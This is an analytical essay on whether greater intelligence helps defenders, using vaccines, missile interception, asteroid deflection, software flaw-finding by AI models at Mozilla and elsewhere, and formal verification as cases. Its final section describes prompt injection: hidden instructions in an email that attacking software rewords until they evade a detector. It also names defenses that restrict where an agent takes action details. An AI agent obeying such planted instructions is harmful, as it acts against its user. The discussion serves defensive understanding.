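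Researchers could instead deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, which is quicker but puts them in danger. A trial limited to healthy young adults also may not show how well the vaccine protects older people. Researchers could also measure antibodies instead of waiting for illness. Regulators already approve updated flu vaccines each year without a new trial of whether they prevent flu. For a new virus, researchers would first have to find out which antibody levels protect people, and better knowledge of the immune system might help them do that sooner.

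The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. Moderna's vaccine would have had to be ready 242 days sooner to meet that goal, and faster design could have saved at most two of those days. CEPI, the international organization that promotes the goal, plans to save most of the time through preparation. It wants prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, as well as trial sites and factories that can start at short notice.

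Delivery also takes time. It took until about November 2021, nearly a year after the first authorizations, for half of the world's people to receive a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By then, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received one.

Even 100 days may be too long. If infections doubled every week and nothing else held them back, they would grow about 20,000-fold in that time. An outbreak that a wastewater laboratory noticed at 100 infections would reach about 2 million before the vaccine was ready. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to four weeks, the outbreak would reach only about 1,200 infections. So a protector facing a fast virus would need something that worked in the first few weeks, such as isolating infected people or handing out good masks.

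### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

For the first three to five minutes after launch, the engines of an intercontinental ballistic missile produce a bright plume that satellites can see. Hitting the missile during this boost phase could stop it before it releases its warheads and any decoys. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates how much time a defender would have against two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 and the faster-burning, solid-fueled Hwasong-18.

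| Event | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| The defender knows the missile's course well enough to fire | 65 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Last chance to hit it and protect the whole continental US | 260 seconds | 145 seconds |

Most of the delay before detection comes from waiting for the missile to climb above any clouds. Analysis then takes only 15 to 20 seconds. If a superintelligence worked out the course instantly, the interceptor would have 215 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 instead of 195, or 115 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18 instead of 100.

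These figures include no time for deciding whether to fire. Giving people 30 seconds to decide would reduce an interceptor's range against either missile by 120 to 135 km. This loss is serious because ships and drones would have to stay 100 to 200 km off the coast to be safe from North Korean defenses.

An instant decision wouldn't be enough to stop a Hwasong-18 heading for Boston from north-central North Korea. The American Physical Society found no safe place outside China and Russia from which even a 5 km per second interceptor could reach the missile in time. Interceptors based in China or Russia could do much better, since the missile would be flying toward them, but those countries would have to agree.

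Interceptors in orbit do not need a safe base nearby. However, each one is over North Korea for only a small part of its orbit, so the defender needs a great many to keep enough in range at all times. The American Physical Society's estimates below are for interceptors that reach 4 km per second and never fail.

| Attack | Interceptors in orbit if firing is automatic | Interceptors in orbit with 30 seconds to decide |
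|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

An AI that decided as well as people do, but instantly, could reduce the number of orbiting interceptors a country needs against ten Hwasong-18 missiles by 20,000. The country would still need 16,000 interceptors in orbit.

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models how far faster decisions can extend a missile interceptor's reach. The reach is roughly the interceptor's speed multiplied by the time between its release and the end of the missile's burn. Russia's Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. If the defender takes 45 seconds to release an interceptor that flies at 4 km per second, it can reach targets up to 4 × (186 − 45) = 564 km away. Cutting the delay to 15 seconds extends this to 684 km, and cutting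 it to zero extends it to 744 km, the most that faster decisions can achieve. A 6 km per second interceptor could reach 846 km even with the 45-second delay.

The delay also gives the defender time to avoid mistakes. Stein and colleagues warn that a system with only 15 seconds might fire at a peaceful space launch. A more intelligent system could probably distinguish a peaceful launch from an attack sooner, but only if the two looked different in the first few seconds of sensor data.

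The United States is trying to build such interceptors as part of Golden Dome, a missile defense program that President Trump ordered in January 2025. None was operational as of August 2026, according to *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026). *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that 12 contractors have passed ground tests and will begin flight tests in 2027.

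The program's head, General Michael Guetlein, plans to use existing systems for a first stage in 2028 and newer technology for a second in 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes spending for Congress, estimated that stopping ten missiles in their boost phase would take 7,800 satellites. Guetlein told lawmakers in April that the program would not produce the orbital interceptors if they proved unaffordable, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

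### Deflecting an asteroid

On September 26, 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters wide that orbits a larger one. DART weighed about 580 kg and hit at about 6 km per second. The impact changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimeters per second and shortened its orbit of nearly 12 hours by about 33 minutes. Rock thrown backward by the crash gave the asteroid an extra push, so the total change in speed was about 3.6 times what DART's momentum alone would have caused.

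A change this small can be enough if it comes early. When a spacecraft pushes an asteroid along its direction of travel, the asteroid's orbit around the Sun also becomes slightly longer or shorter, so it arrives earlier or later on every lap. After several laps, its position has shifted by roughly

d ≈ 3 × Δv × t

where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time since the push. To turn a direct hit into a miss, the shift has to be at least about the Earth's radius, or 6,400 km. The table applies this to an asteroid like Dimorphos heading for the center of the Earth.

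| Time between push and arrival | Necessary change in speed | DART-sized impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.7 mm per second | 1 |
| 10 years | 6.7 mm per second | 3 |
| 5 years | 13.5 mm per second | 5 |
| 2 years | 34 mm per second | 13 |

NASA's DART mission took about five years, from the start of preliminary design in June 2017 to launch in November 2021 and impact with the asteroid ten months later. If astronomers found a similar asteroid ten years before it was due to hit the Earth, a mission that took as long as DART would arrive with five years left, and five impacts would be needed. If the spacecraft were already in storage and needed only a year to fly there, three would be enough. If astronomers found the asteroid twenty years before it was due, two would be enough even on DART's schedule.

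Telescopes that find asteroids early may help more than faster planning once an asteroid is on its way. Planners can choose a route that makes the spacecraft hit harder, but they can't shorten the flight much without a more powerful rocket. They also can't calculate exactly how much the impact will change the asteroid's course until somebody has measured its mass and what it is made of, which may require sending another spacecraft first.

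An asteroid's size matters even more. One ten times as wide as Dimorphos would have about a thousand times the mass, and deflecting it with 25 years of warning would take about a thousand DART-sized impacts. A nuclear explosion could push much harder, but nobody has tested one on an asteroid.

### Can a smarter planner raise the ceiling?

Kording and Marinescu's model has a ceiling because P stays fixed while I grows. But a protector with enough time could use its intelligence to increase P, for example by designing lighter interceptors, running factories that need few workers, or storing finished spacecraft near a launch site. It could also find a response that skips the slowest step, as antibody tests may do for vaccine trials.

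This can greatly increase output in the formula. In the earlier example with τ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, suppose that every hundredfold increase in intelligence also brings a tenfold increase in physical means. Output would then be about 18 instead of 1.98 at I = 100, and about 198 at I = 10,000. The ceiling disappears as long as more intelligence keeps producing more physical means, even if physical means grow much more slowly.

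Kording and Marinescu expect physical inputs to grow slowly. They note that the capital American businesses use in production grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. The ceiling in their model is proportional to physical inputs (P), so it would double about every 21 years if those inputs grew at that rate. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline has slowed.

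A reader of Kording's essay objected that robots may be limited mainly by their intelligence rather than their hardware. If so, smarter AI could make existing robots far more useful, and those robots could help build more robots and factories. The objection seems strong because the historical growth rates come from a world where people had to operate or supervise most machines. If automation raised the growth of physical inputs to 34% a year, the ceiling would double about every two and a half years.

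Cheaper manufacturing could greatly reduce the cost of orbital interceptors. Payload, a space industry publication, reports that the CBO assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, far below the current commercial price of about $4,200 per kilogram that Stein and colleagues give for a Falcon 9 rocket. Even with such cheap launches, the 7,800 satellites would cost about $723 billion over 20 years, because each one costs $22 million and lasts only about five years. Four generations of them come to about $690 billion before operating costs. Making them for a tenth of the price would save more than $600 billion.

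Short lifetimes also limit how many satellites a factory can keep in orbit. If each satellite lasts five years, a factory that makes 1,560 a year can maintain a constellation of at most 7,800. To exceed that, the protector has to expand the factory or build longer-lasting satellites, and both take time. The American Physical Society estimates that designing and building a system to stop ten North Korean missiles would take a decade or more.

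Physics will probably limit what better design can achieve in some places. A faster interceptor needs more fuel, and that extra fuel also has to be accelerated. Stein and colleagues quote an estimate that an interceptor capable of 9.9 km per second would weigh nearly 20 tons. A smarter designer might reduce that weight with better materials or a new kind of engine, but would still be bound by the laws of motion.

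Whether a smarter protector can remove the ceiling therefore depends on how much time it has. It can't do so during an attack that lasts minutes. Over a few years, it can raise the ceiling, perhaps by a lot if AI can run factories with little help. Over several decades, it could remove the ceiling for some threats. For example, enough telescopes and stored spacecraft might make the world almost completely safe from asteroids the size of Dimorphos.

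Someone also has to agree to fund the preparations. The US Air Force began a program to develop orbital interceptors in 1961, and the idea has returned several times without producing a working system. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion of its 2027 Golden Dome budget through a one-time spending bill. Senate appropriators objected that this put a long-term program at risk, and proposed $9.4 billion in regular funding instead. A more intelligent planner might make the interceptors cheap enough to settle the funding dispute, or find a better use for the money, but Congress would still have to approve the plan years before any missiles were launched.

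## Can a defender close every way in?

Stopping an attack that has already begun takes equipment and time, so defenders would often rather leave attackers no way to begin one. A system's attack surface is the set of all points where someone could attack it. If that set is finite and the defender can cover all of it, the defender can finish the work, and greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker. Software may come closest to meeting these conditions, and the huge number of flaws that AI found in 2026 provides a partial test.

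### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when an attacker and a defender both increase their efforts. They describe a conflict with a contest success function:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success, such as the amount of territory captured. Investment can mean money or capability. A better tool for finding software flaws counts as a larger investment, so the function can also describe what happens when both sides get smarter.

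Some earlier writers on military strategy treated the balance between attack and defense as a single ratio. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to defeat $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, which may be false. A wall along half a border is of little use, because attackers can go around it, but a wall along the whole border may keep them out. They think something similar happened in 1940, when the German army went around France's Maginot Line. France hadn't extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. With twice the resources on both sides, France would plausibly have done better.

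Their model of a ground invasion illustrates the effect. Suppose a front has 10 points where the attacker might strike, and each has room for at most 1 unit of force. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates its force at a few points and loses 2 units for every defending unit it meets there.

With 2 units on each side, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker sends 1 unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. With 1 unit on each side, only 0.8 would get through, so growth helps the attacker at first. With 4 units on each side, the amount falls back to 0.8, and with 5, nothing gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

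They found the same pattern in software. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows and the defender doesn't, so the attacker gains one whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random, the expected number of zero days is

E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D))/N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any particular one. The table shows the result for a program with 10 flaws when both sides make the same effort. The last column gives the effort an attacker would need in order to expect one zero day against that defender.

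| Effort on each side | Chance that the defender missed a flaw | Expected zero days | Effort needed for one zero day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | No amount is enough |

At 10 units, the defender has reached a ceiling that holds against any opponent, like a player of noughts and crosses who makes no mistakes. But on the way there, zero days increase as the defender goes from 2 units to 5, so better tools temporarily make things worse.

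### Why missiles are different

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, although it can also arise without them. The table applies them to software and to missiles fired at a warship.

| Condition | Meaning | Software flaws | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local defense superiority | An attack fails wherever the defender has full coverage | Holds, because an attacker can't use a flaw that the defender has fixed | Holds, because an intercepted missile can't hit the ship |
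| Defensive saturation | With enough investment, the defender fully covers every point | Holds if the number of flaws is finite and nobody adds more | Doubtful, because interceptors would get in each other's way |
| Gap exploitation | At some lower investment, the attacker is likely to be well ahead at one point or more | Holds, because the two sides find different flaws | Holds, because some interceptors miss |
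| Aggregative success | The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, and has some success if it succeeds anywhere | Holds | Holds |

Gaps give the attacker some success at low investment, and saturation removes those gaps at high investment. A ship's defenders would need something like a solid wall of interceptors to achieve saturation. Without it, the expected number of hits follows a simpler model, which Garfinkel and Dafoe take from a textbook on combat:

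E[S] = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors, which the defender divides equally among the missiles. P is the chance that one interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a missile that gets through hits the ship. If P is 80%, Q is 100% and the defender has two interceptors for every missile, each missile has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of getting through. An attack with 100 missiles then produces 4 hits on average, and one with 1,000 produces 40, even though the defender also has ten times as many interceptors.

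A more intelligent defender could gain a great deal by guiding each interceptor more accurately, within the physical limits on where an interceptor can fly. If P rises to 90%, the expected number of hits from 1,000 missiles falls from 40 to 10, and at 99% it falls to 0.1. The formula also assumes that the two interceptors fail independently. If a decoy fools one, it will probably fool the other too, and the second will add much less than the formula implies.

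Defense against swarms of small drones falls in between. Defending drones could hover around the target, coordinate their movements and destroy several attackers one after another, so they might be able to fill the air around it in a way that missiles can't. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

### What the software result depends on

The fall to zero in the software model depends on the number of flaws being finite, which is true of any fixed program because a program is a finite list of instructions. But the model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and programmers change most important programs every week.

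Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a month, and at the end of each month the defender finds and repairs the same share of the flaws present. The number of flaws eventually settles at the levels below.

| Share of flaws that the defender finds each month | Flaws just before the search | Flaws just after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 90% | 111 | 11 |
| 99% | 101 | 1 |

A better search greatly reduces the number of flaws left afterward, but the number just before each search never falls below 100, because each month's new flaws remain until the defender looks for them. The defender can solve this by checking new code before releasing it. If it finds 99% of the flaws then, only about one a month reaches users. Attackers usually can't do the same, because they often see a program only after its release.

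Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If there are 10 flaws and each side spends 5 units of effort, the defender will also find about half of the flaws the attacker finds, which leaves the attacker with 2.5 zero days. If both sides used the same tool and found the same 5 flaws, the attacker would have none. If the attacker searched only where the defender hadn't, it would have 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may find more similar sets of flaws than people do, which would favor the defender. They consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous because more searching helps the attacker at first, while more overlap helps the defender.

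Their last assumption is that each unit of effort finds a new flaw until none are left. In practice, searchers often find the same flaw again, and some flaws are much harder to find than others. If each unit of effort instead finds a random flaw, possibly one already found, the attacker's number of zero days still rises and then falls as both sides search more, but it falls much more slowly. With 10 flaws and 10 units of effort each, the attacker would still have about 2.3 zero days. At 20 units each it would have about 1.1, and at 50 units about 0.05. The number approaches zero but never reaches it, so the defender always gains a little from searching more.

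### Is it worth looking for flaws?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws in software made people safer. If a program has a great many flaws, one that a defender finds is probably not one an attacker would have found, so fixing it does very little to hinder attackers. Rescorla also looked for signs that programs were running out of flaws, and couldn't rule out that people kept finding them at a constant rate for years.

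For a long time, the best data on this came from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at RAND, an American research institute. They studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs or methods for attacking through such a flaw. After a year, other people had found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this supports Rescorla but don't consider it conclusive.

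Their model can accommodate both. Suppose defenders find 5.7% of all flaws in a year, which puts them near the start of the curve, and attackers find the same share. If both sides became nine times as good at finding flaws, attackers would have more than four times as many zero days. Both would have to become about 17 times as good before attackers had fewer than at the beginning. Rescorla's pessimism fits the early part of the curve, and someone with data only from that part could not see the later decline.

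Publishing a fix also puts users who haven't yet updated in more danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what the flaw was. AI makes this easier. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reported that Mozilla, which develops the Firefox web browser, had found signs that the AI model GLM 5.3 could use a Firefox patch to attack older versions. OpenAI tested a related skill with a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and wrote 948 working attacks that give an intruder greater control of a computer.

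A small example shows how this affects Rescorla's argument. Suppose that if the defender leaves a certain flaw alone, attackers have a 5% chance of finding it within a year and could use it against everyone. On average, 5% of users would be at risk. Now suppose the defender publishes a fix instead, and attackers learn of the flaw from it. The 10% of users who are slow to update would then be at risk, so publishing the fix would do more harm than good in that year.

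But if AI raises the attackers' chance of finding the flaw by themselves to 50%, the fix cuts the share of users at risk from 50% to 10%, and faster updates would cut it further. AI therefore strengthens the case for finding flaws as long as attackers have it too, and it makes fast updates much more valuable. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) announced the faster release schedule that Firefox has followed since September 2026.

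### Is Firefox running out of flaws?

Firefox is probably the best public test of whether a defender can find every flaw in a large program. Its developers have worked on its security for over twenty years, and they publish a lot about what they find.

Early in 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks searching Firefox for flaws with its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found 22. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April.

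Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) draws a bold conclusion from this: the defects are finite, and defenders will soon be able to find them all. Until recently, elite researchers could find flaws that no automated tool could. That favored attackers, who could spend months of expert work on a single flaw, while defenders had to find every one. Mozilla's engineers haven't come across any type of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. If every flaw becomes easy to find, attackers no longer gain an advantage by spending months looking for one.

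Mozilla also hasn't seen the AI find a flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and takes this as a sign that later models won't uncover entirely new kinds of flaws. Its other reason is that programmers design Firefox in separate parts so that people can understand it. The first reason seems weak, because an AI about as good as the best researchers would mostly find flaws they could find, whether or not there are others. The second is better, but flaws often come from unexpected interactions between parts. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand. The difficulty of finding flaws might then grow as fast as the ability to find them.

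Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old and had survived years of fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month through 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

Better models caused only part of the jump from 22 flaws to 271, which also includes the returns to more copies and better tools. Earlier models had produced too many false alarms to be useful. Mozilla's engineers then built a system in which the AI tests each suspected flaw by writing an input that triggers it. They ran many copies at once on different files and connected the system to the rest of their work, including removing duplicates and releasing fixes.

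By May, Mozilla still hadn't found all of Firefox's hidden flaws, and later releases suggest that it hadn't by the fall either. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reported that Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 flaws.

| Group of flaws | Total | High severity | Share that is high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 22 | 14 | 64% |
| Found by Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 180 | 66% |
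| All flaws with public identifiers fixed in Firefox 159 | 167 | 108 | 65% |

The share of serious flaws hardly changed, so there is no sign that the serious ones are running out first. The fall from 271 to 167 doesn't show that flaws in general are running out either, because the two figures count different things and the faster schedule means each release contains fewer weeks of work. Mozilla has also begun to publish a separate notice for each flaw it finds internally, instead of grouping many together. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that such counts aren't a reliable measure of security.

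In November, EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more undisclosed flaws in Firefox. By then, Mozilla had been searching with AI for about nine months. If most of these flaws were old, the Claude models had missed them, which would mean that different AI systems find fairly different flaws. If most came from recent changes to the code, there could be almost no old flaws left to find, while programmers keep adding new ones.

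The developers could find out by recording when each flaw entered the code. If the flaws they find are increasingly recent, the old ones are running out. They could also have two AI systems search the same version independently and compare the results. Suppose one system finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are the same. The second system found half of the flaws that the first one found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Together they found 80, so about 20 remain. The estimate would be too low if both systems tended to miss the same difficult flaws, and similar AI systems probably do.

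### Protection that doesn't need every flaw

Firefox has some protection even against flaws its defenders haven't found. The browser runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that can't freely use the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it, and may then have to get past protections in the operating system.

These layers multiply the value of a better search. Suppose an attack has to get through three layers that fail independently, and each has a 50% chance of containing a flaw the attacker knows. The attacker gets through all three 12.5% of the time. If a smarter defender reduces the chance for each layer to 10%, the attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time. A fivefold improvement in each layer makes a successful attack 125 times less likely.

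A defender can also remove a whole class of attacks with one change. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering shared objects that other code relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each route separately. Its engineers later read the records of the AI's searches and found many attempts at this kind of attack, which the change had stopped. In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a good design reduces N, the number of flaws there are to find. Intelligence seems like it could be especially useful for this task, because one good idea can save thousands of searches.

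Practical constraints limit how quickly defenders can use such ideas. Firefox's developers write some new parts in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors, but they can't put all other work on hold to rewrite decades of older code. AI that can write reliable code cheaply might make that rewrite practical.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw counts as closed once the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything, release it and get users to install it. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring, and most software projects have far fewer people.

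The number of known flaws rose very quickly in 2026. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the 2025 total, and that the security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than it had fixed in any previous full year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume. In the same month, Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counted 52 fixes in a Google Chrome update, four of them for critical flaws.

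VulnCheck found that attackers had used only about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that has hardly changed. But if the total doubled and the share stayed the same, attackers used about twice as many flaws as the year before, roughly 1,400 instead of 700 or fewer. We would expect this increase on the rising part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, but it is weak evidence because attackers may have become more active for other reasons.

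Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it, and others had only recently received the reports. Even so, the gap is far too large for missing ledger updates alone to explain.

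For these projects, better detection soon stops helping. Suppose an AI reports 100 real flaws a month to volunteers who can fix 20. The backlog grows by 80 a month. If a smarter AI reported 200, the backlog would grow by 180, and the project would be no safer unless the reports also helped the volunteers choose the most dangerous flaws to fix first. If attackers can find the same flaws, the project stays vulnerable to every one the volunteers haven't fixed.

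AI can also write fixes, as GPT-6 Cyber did for Firefox, and this may matter more than finding more flaws. The remaining delay would then come from testing and installation. A hospital may hesitate to update a scanner it can't do without, and some manufacturers of old routers and cameras no longer release updates. In the model, such devices keep the defender's effective effort low however intelligent its tools become.

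The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view by looking at attacks. On November 24, according to CyberScoop, it reported that attacks had risen markedly since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

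So far, most victims would probably have gained more from doing ordinary security work promptly than from having a smarter defender. AI could still provide much of that benefit by doing this work for everyone who now neglects it. The agency's evidence is somewhat biased, because novel attacks are more likely to escape notice. It also describes what attackers did with the models they had in the fall of 2026, and stronger attackers may rely less on victims' neglect.

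### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Searching for flaws can never quite show that none remain. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to get through them. Formal verification uses logic to prove that a program has some property for every input, without trying each one.

Suppose a program holds a list and a user asks for item number i. If the program doesn't check the request, asking for an item past the end of the list might return someone else's password from neighboring memory. A programmer can prove that this can't happen by showing that every path through the code that leads to the list first confirms that i is within range. The proof covers every possible request, so no attacker can find an exception by thinking harder.

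The classic example is seL4, a kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, uses it to explain why so few people verify software. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 for each line of code, and took 20 person-years. At the same rate, verifying a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of a large web browser, would take about 46,000 person-years.

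Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs so easy to produce that verification becomes common. Proofs suit AI because a small program, the proof checker, tests each step. If the AI makes something up, the checker rejects it and the AI tries again. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand its proof, as long as the checker works and the statement the AI proved is the right one. Galois, a company that sells formal verification, makes the same case in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* and points to AI's recent success with mathematical proofs.

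In October 2026, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem provided strong evidence for this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. In the process, Claude found flaws that people had missed for years.

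The project started from existing fuzzing tests, which pass random data to one part of a library and check whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude replaced the random samples in 239 such tests with proofs about every possible input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs show that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

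Within those limits, a superintelligent attacker could not crash one of these programs with a 10-megabyte file, just as it could not beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses. More intelligence would bring the defender no further benefit for that particular property, but it would still help the defender prove further properties and cover other programs.

A very large amount of software remains unverified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* by astrangeattractor recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk bet, and using other defenses for larger ones. Many important systems are much larger. But the proofs for 123 libraries would have seemed out of reach a few years ago, so this limit could soon rise a lot.

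### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, but the specification can be wrong. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works, and specifies only that its output must be in order. A program that throws away the input and returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

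Mistakes like this also happen in serious work. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Claude helped Succinct, a cryptography company, verify the mathematics behind one of its systems. A mistake in the trusted base, the part of the work that the proof takes for granted, made a theorem weaker than the one in the company's paper. Claude proved the stronger version anyway. A proof checker could not have caught the mistake, because a proof of the weaker theorem would also have been valid.

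The Anthropic and Theorem proofs have a deliberately narrow specification. A program can run without crashing and still accept the wrong password or send private files to a stranger. Defining what a whole browser or hospital network should never do is much harder than defining a crash, and it requires decisions about what people want. A more intelligent AI could help people notice cases they had forgotten, but it could not make those decisions purely by reasoning about the code.

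Proofs about software also rely on assumptions about hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in how modern processors save time by starting work that may turn out to be unnecessary. This work can leave traces from which an attacker can deduce secret data, even if the program contains no mistake. Claude's proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so they don't rely on the compiler to translate the programmer's code correctly. But they assume that the RISC-V processor and the Linux system behave as modeled. The same library on a phone with a different type of processor would need a new proof.

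Encryption is another common assumption, and it would fail if somebody discovered a new attack on the mathematics behind it.

Attackers can also get in through people. An employee may give a password to someone who pretends to work in technical support, and an administrator may sell access or accidentally leave a server open. Good design can reduce the damage, for example by requiring a physical security key that only works with the real website. But if the specification allows an administrator to read the company's files, software proven to follow it will also let a criminal who successfully impersonates the administrator read them.

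Finally, a proof applies to only one version of a program, so somebody has to prove the property again whenever the code changes. If each new proof took as much work as seL4's original one, rapid development would be almost impossible, but an AI that writes both the code and the proof could repeat the work with each change. A company could then refuse to release any code without a valid proof, which would keep new flaws of the kinds the proof covers from reaching users. This would come close to satisfying Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that nobody adds new flaws. Attackers could still violate properties that nobody had thought to specify, and they could still attack older software that nobody had verified.

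## Does an intelligent opponent keep intelligence valuable without limit?

A proof can rule out some attacks for good, but most defenders don't have one. If attackers keep getting smarter, those defenders may never reach a point where they can safely stop improving. But game theorists have proved that in some contests, more intelligence stops helping past a certain level, even against a perfect opponent.

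### The arms race argument

When burglars learn to open this year's locks, the locksmith's job gets harder, and better locks give burglars a reason to learn more. Each side needs more skill as the other improves.

The same pattern occurs in evolution. Foxes catch the slower rabbits, so the faster ones breed, and then only the faster foxes eat. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. He had noticed that old groups of animals in the fossil record were about as likely to die out as young ones, as if millions of years of adaptation had not made them any safer.

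But some evolutionary races end. Certain newts in western North America carry a deadly nerve poison, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. In up to a third of the places that biologists compared in a 2008 study, the local newts' poison was almost harmless to the snakes. A few mutations had given the snakes this resistance, and more poison would hardly have helped the newts.

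A similar argument applies to computer security. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The attacking software rewrites its text until it gets past the defense. Developers could train a detector to recognize the new wording, but the software would then find wording that the improved detector misses. The paper presents the attacker's ability to always move last as a reason to doubt that any defense based on recognizing malicious text can win.

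The defenses that held up best in those tests restrict where an agent may get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. For example, an agent might accept a bank account number only from its user, never from an email. Better wording doesn't help an attacker much against a rule like that, just as more poison doesn't help the newts.

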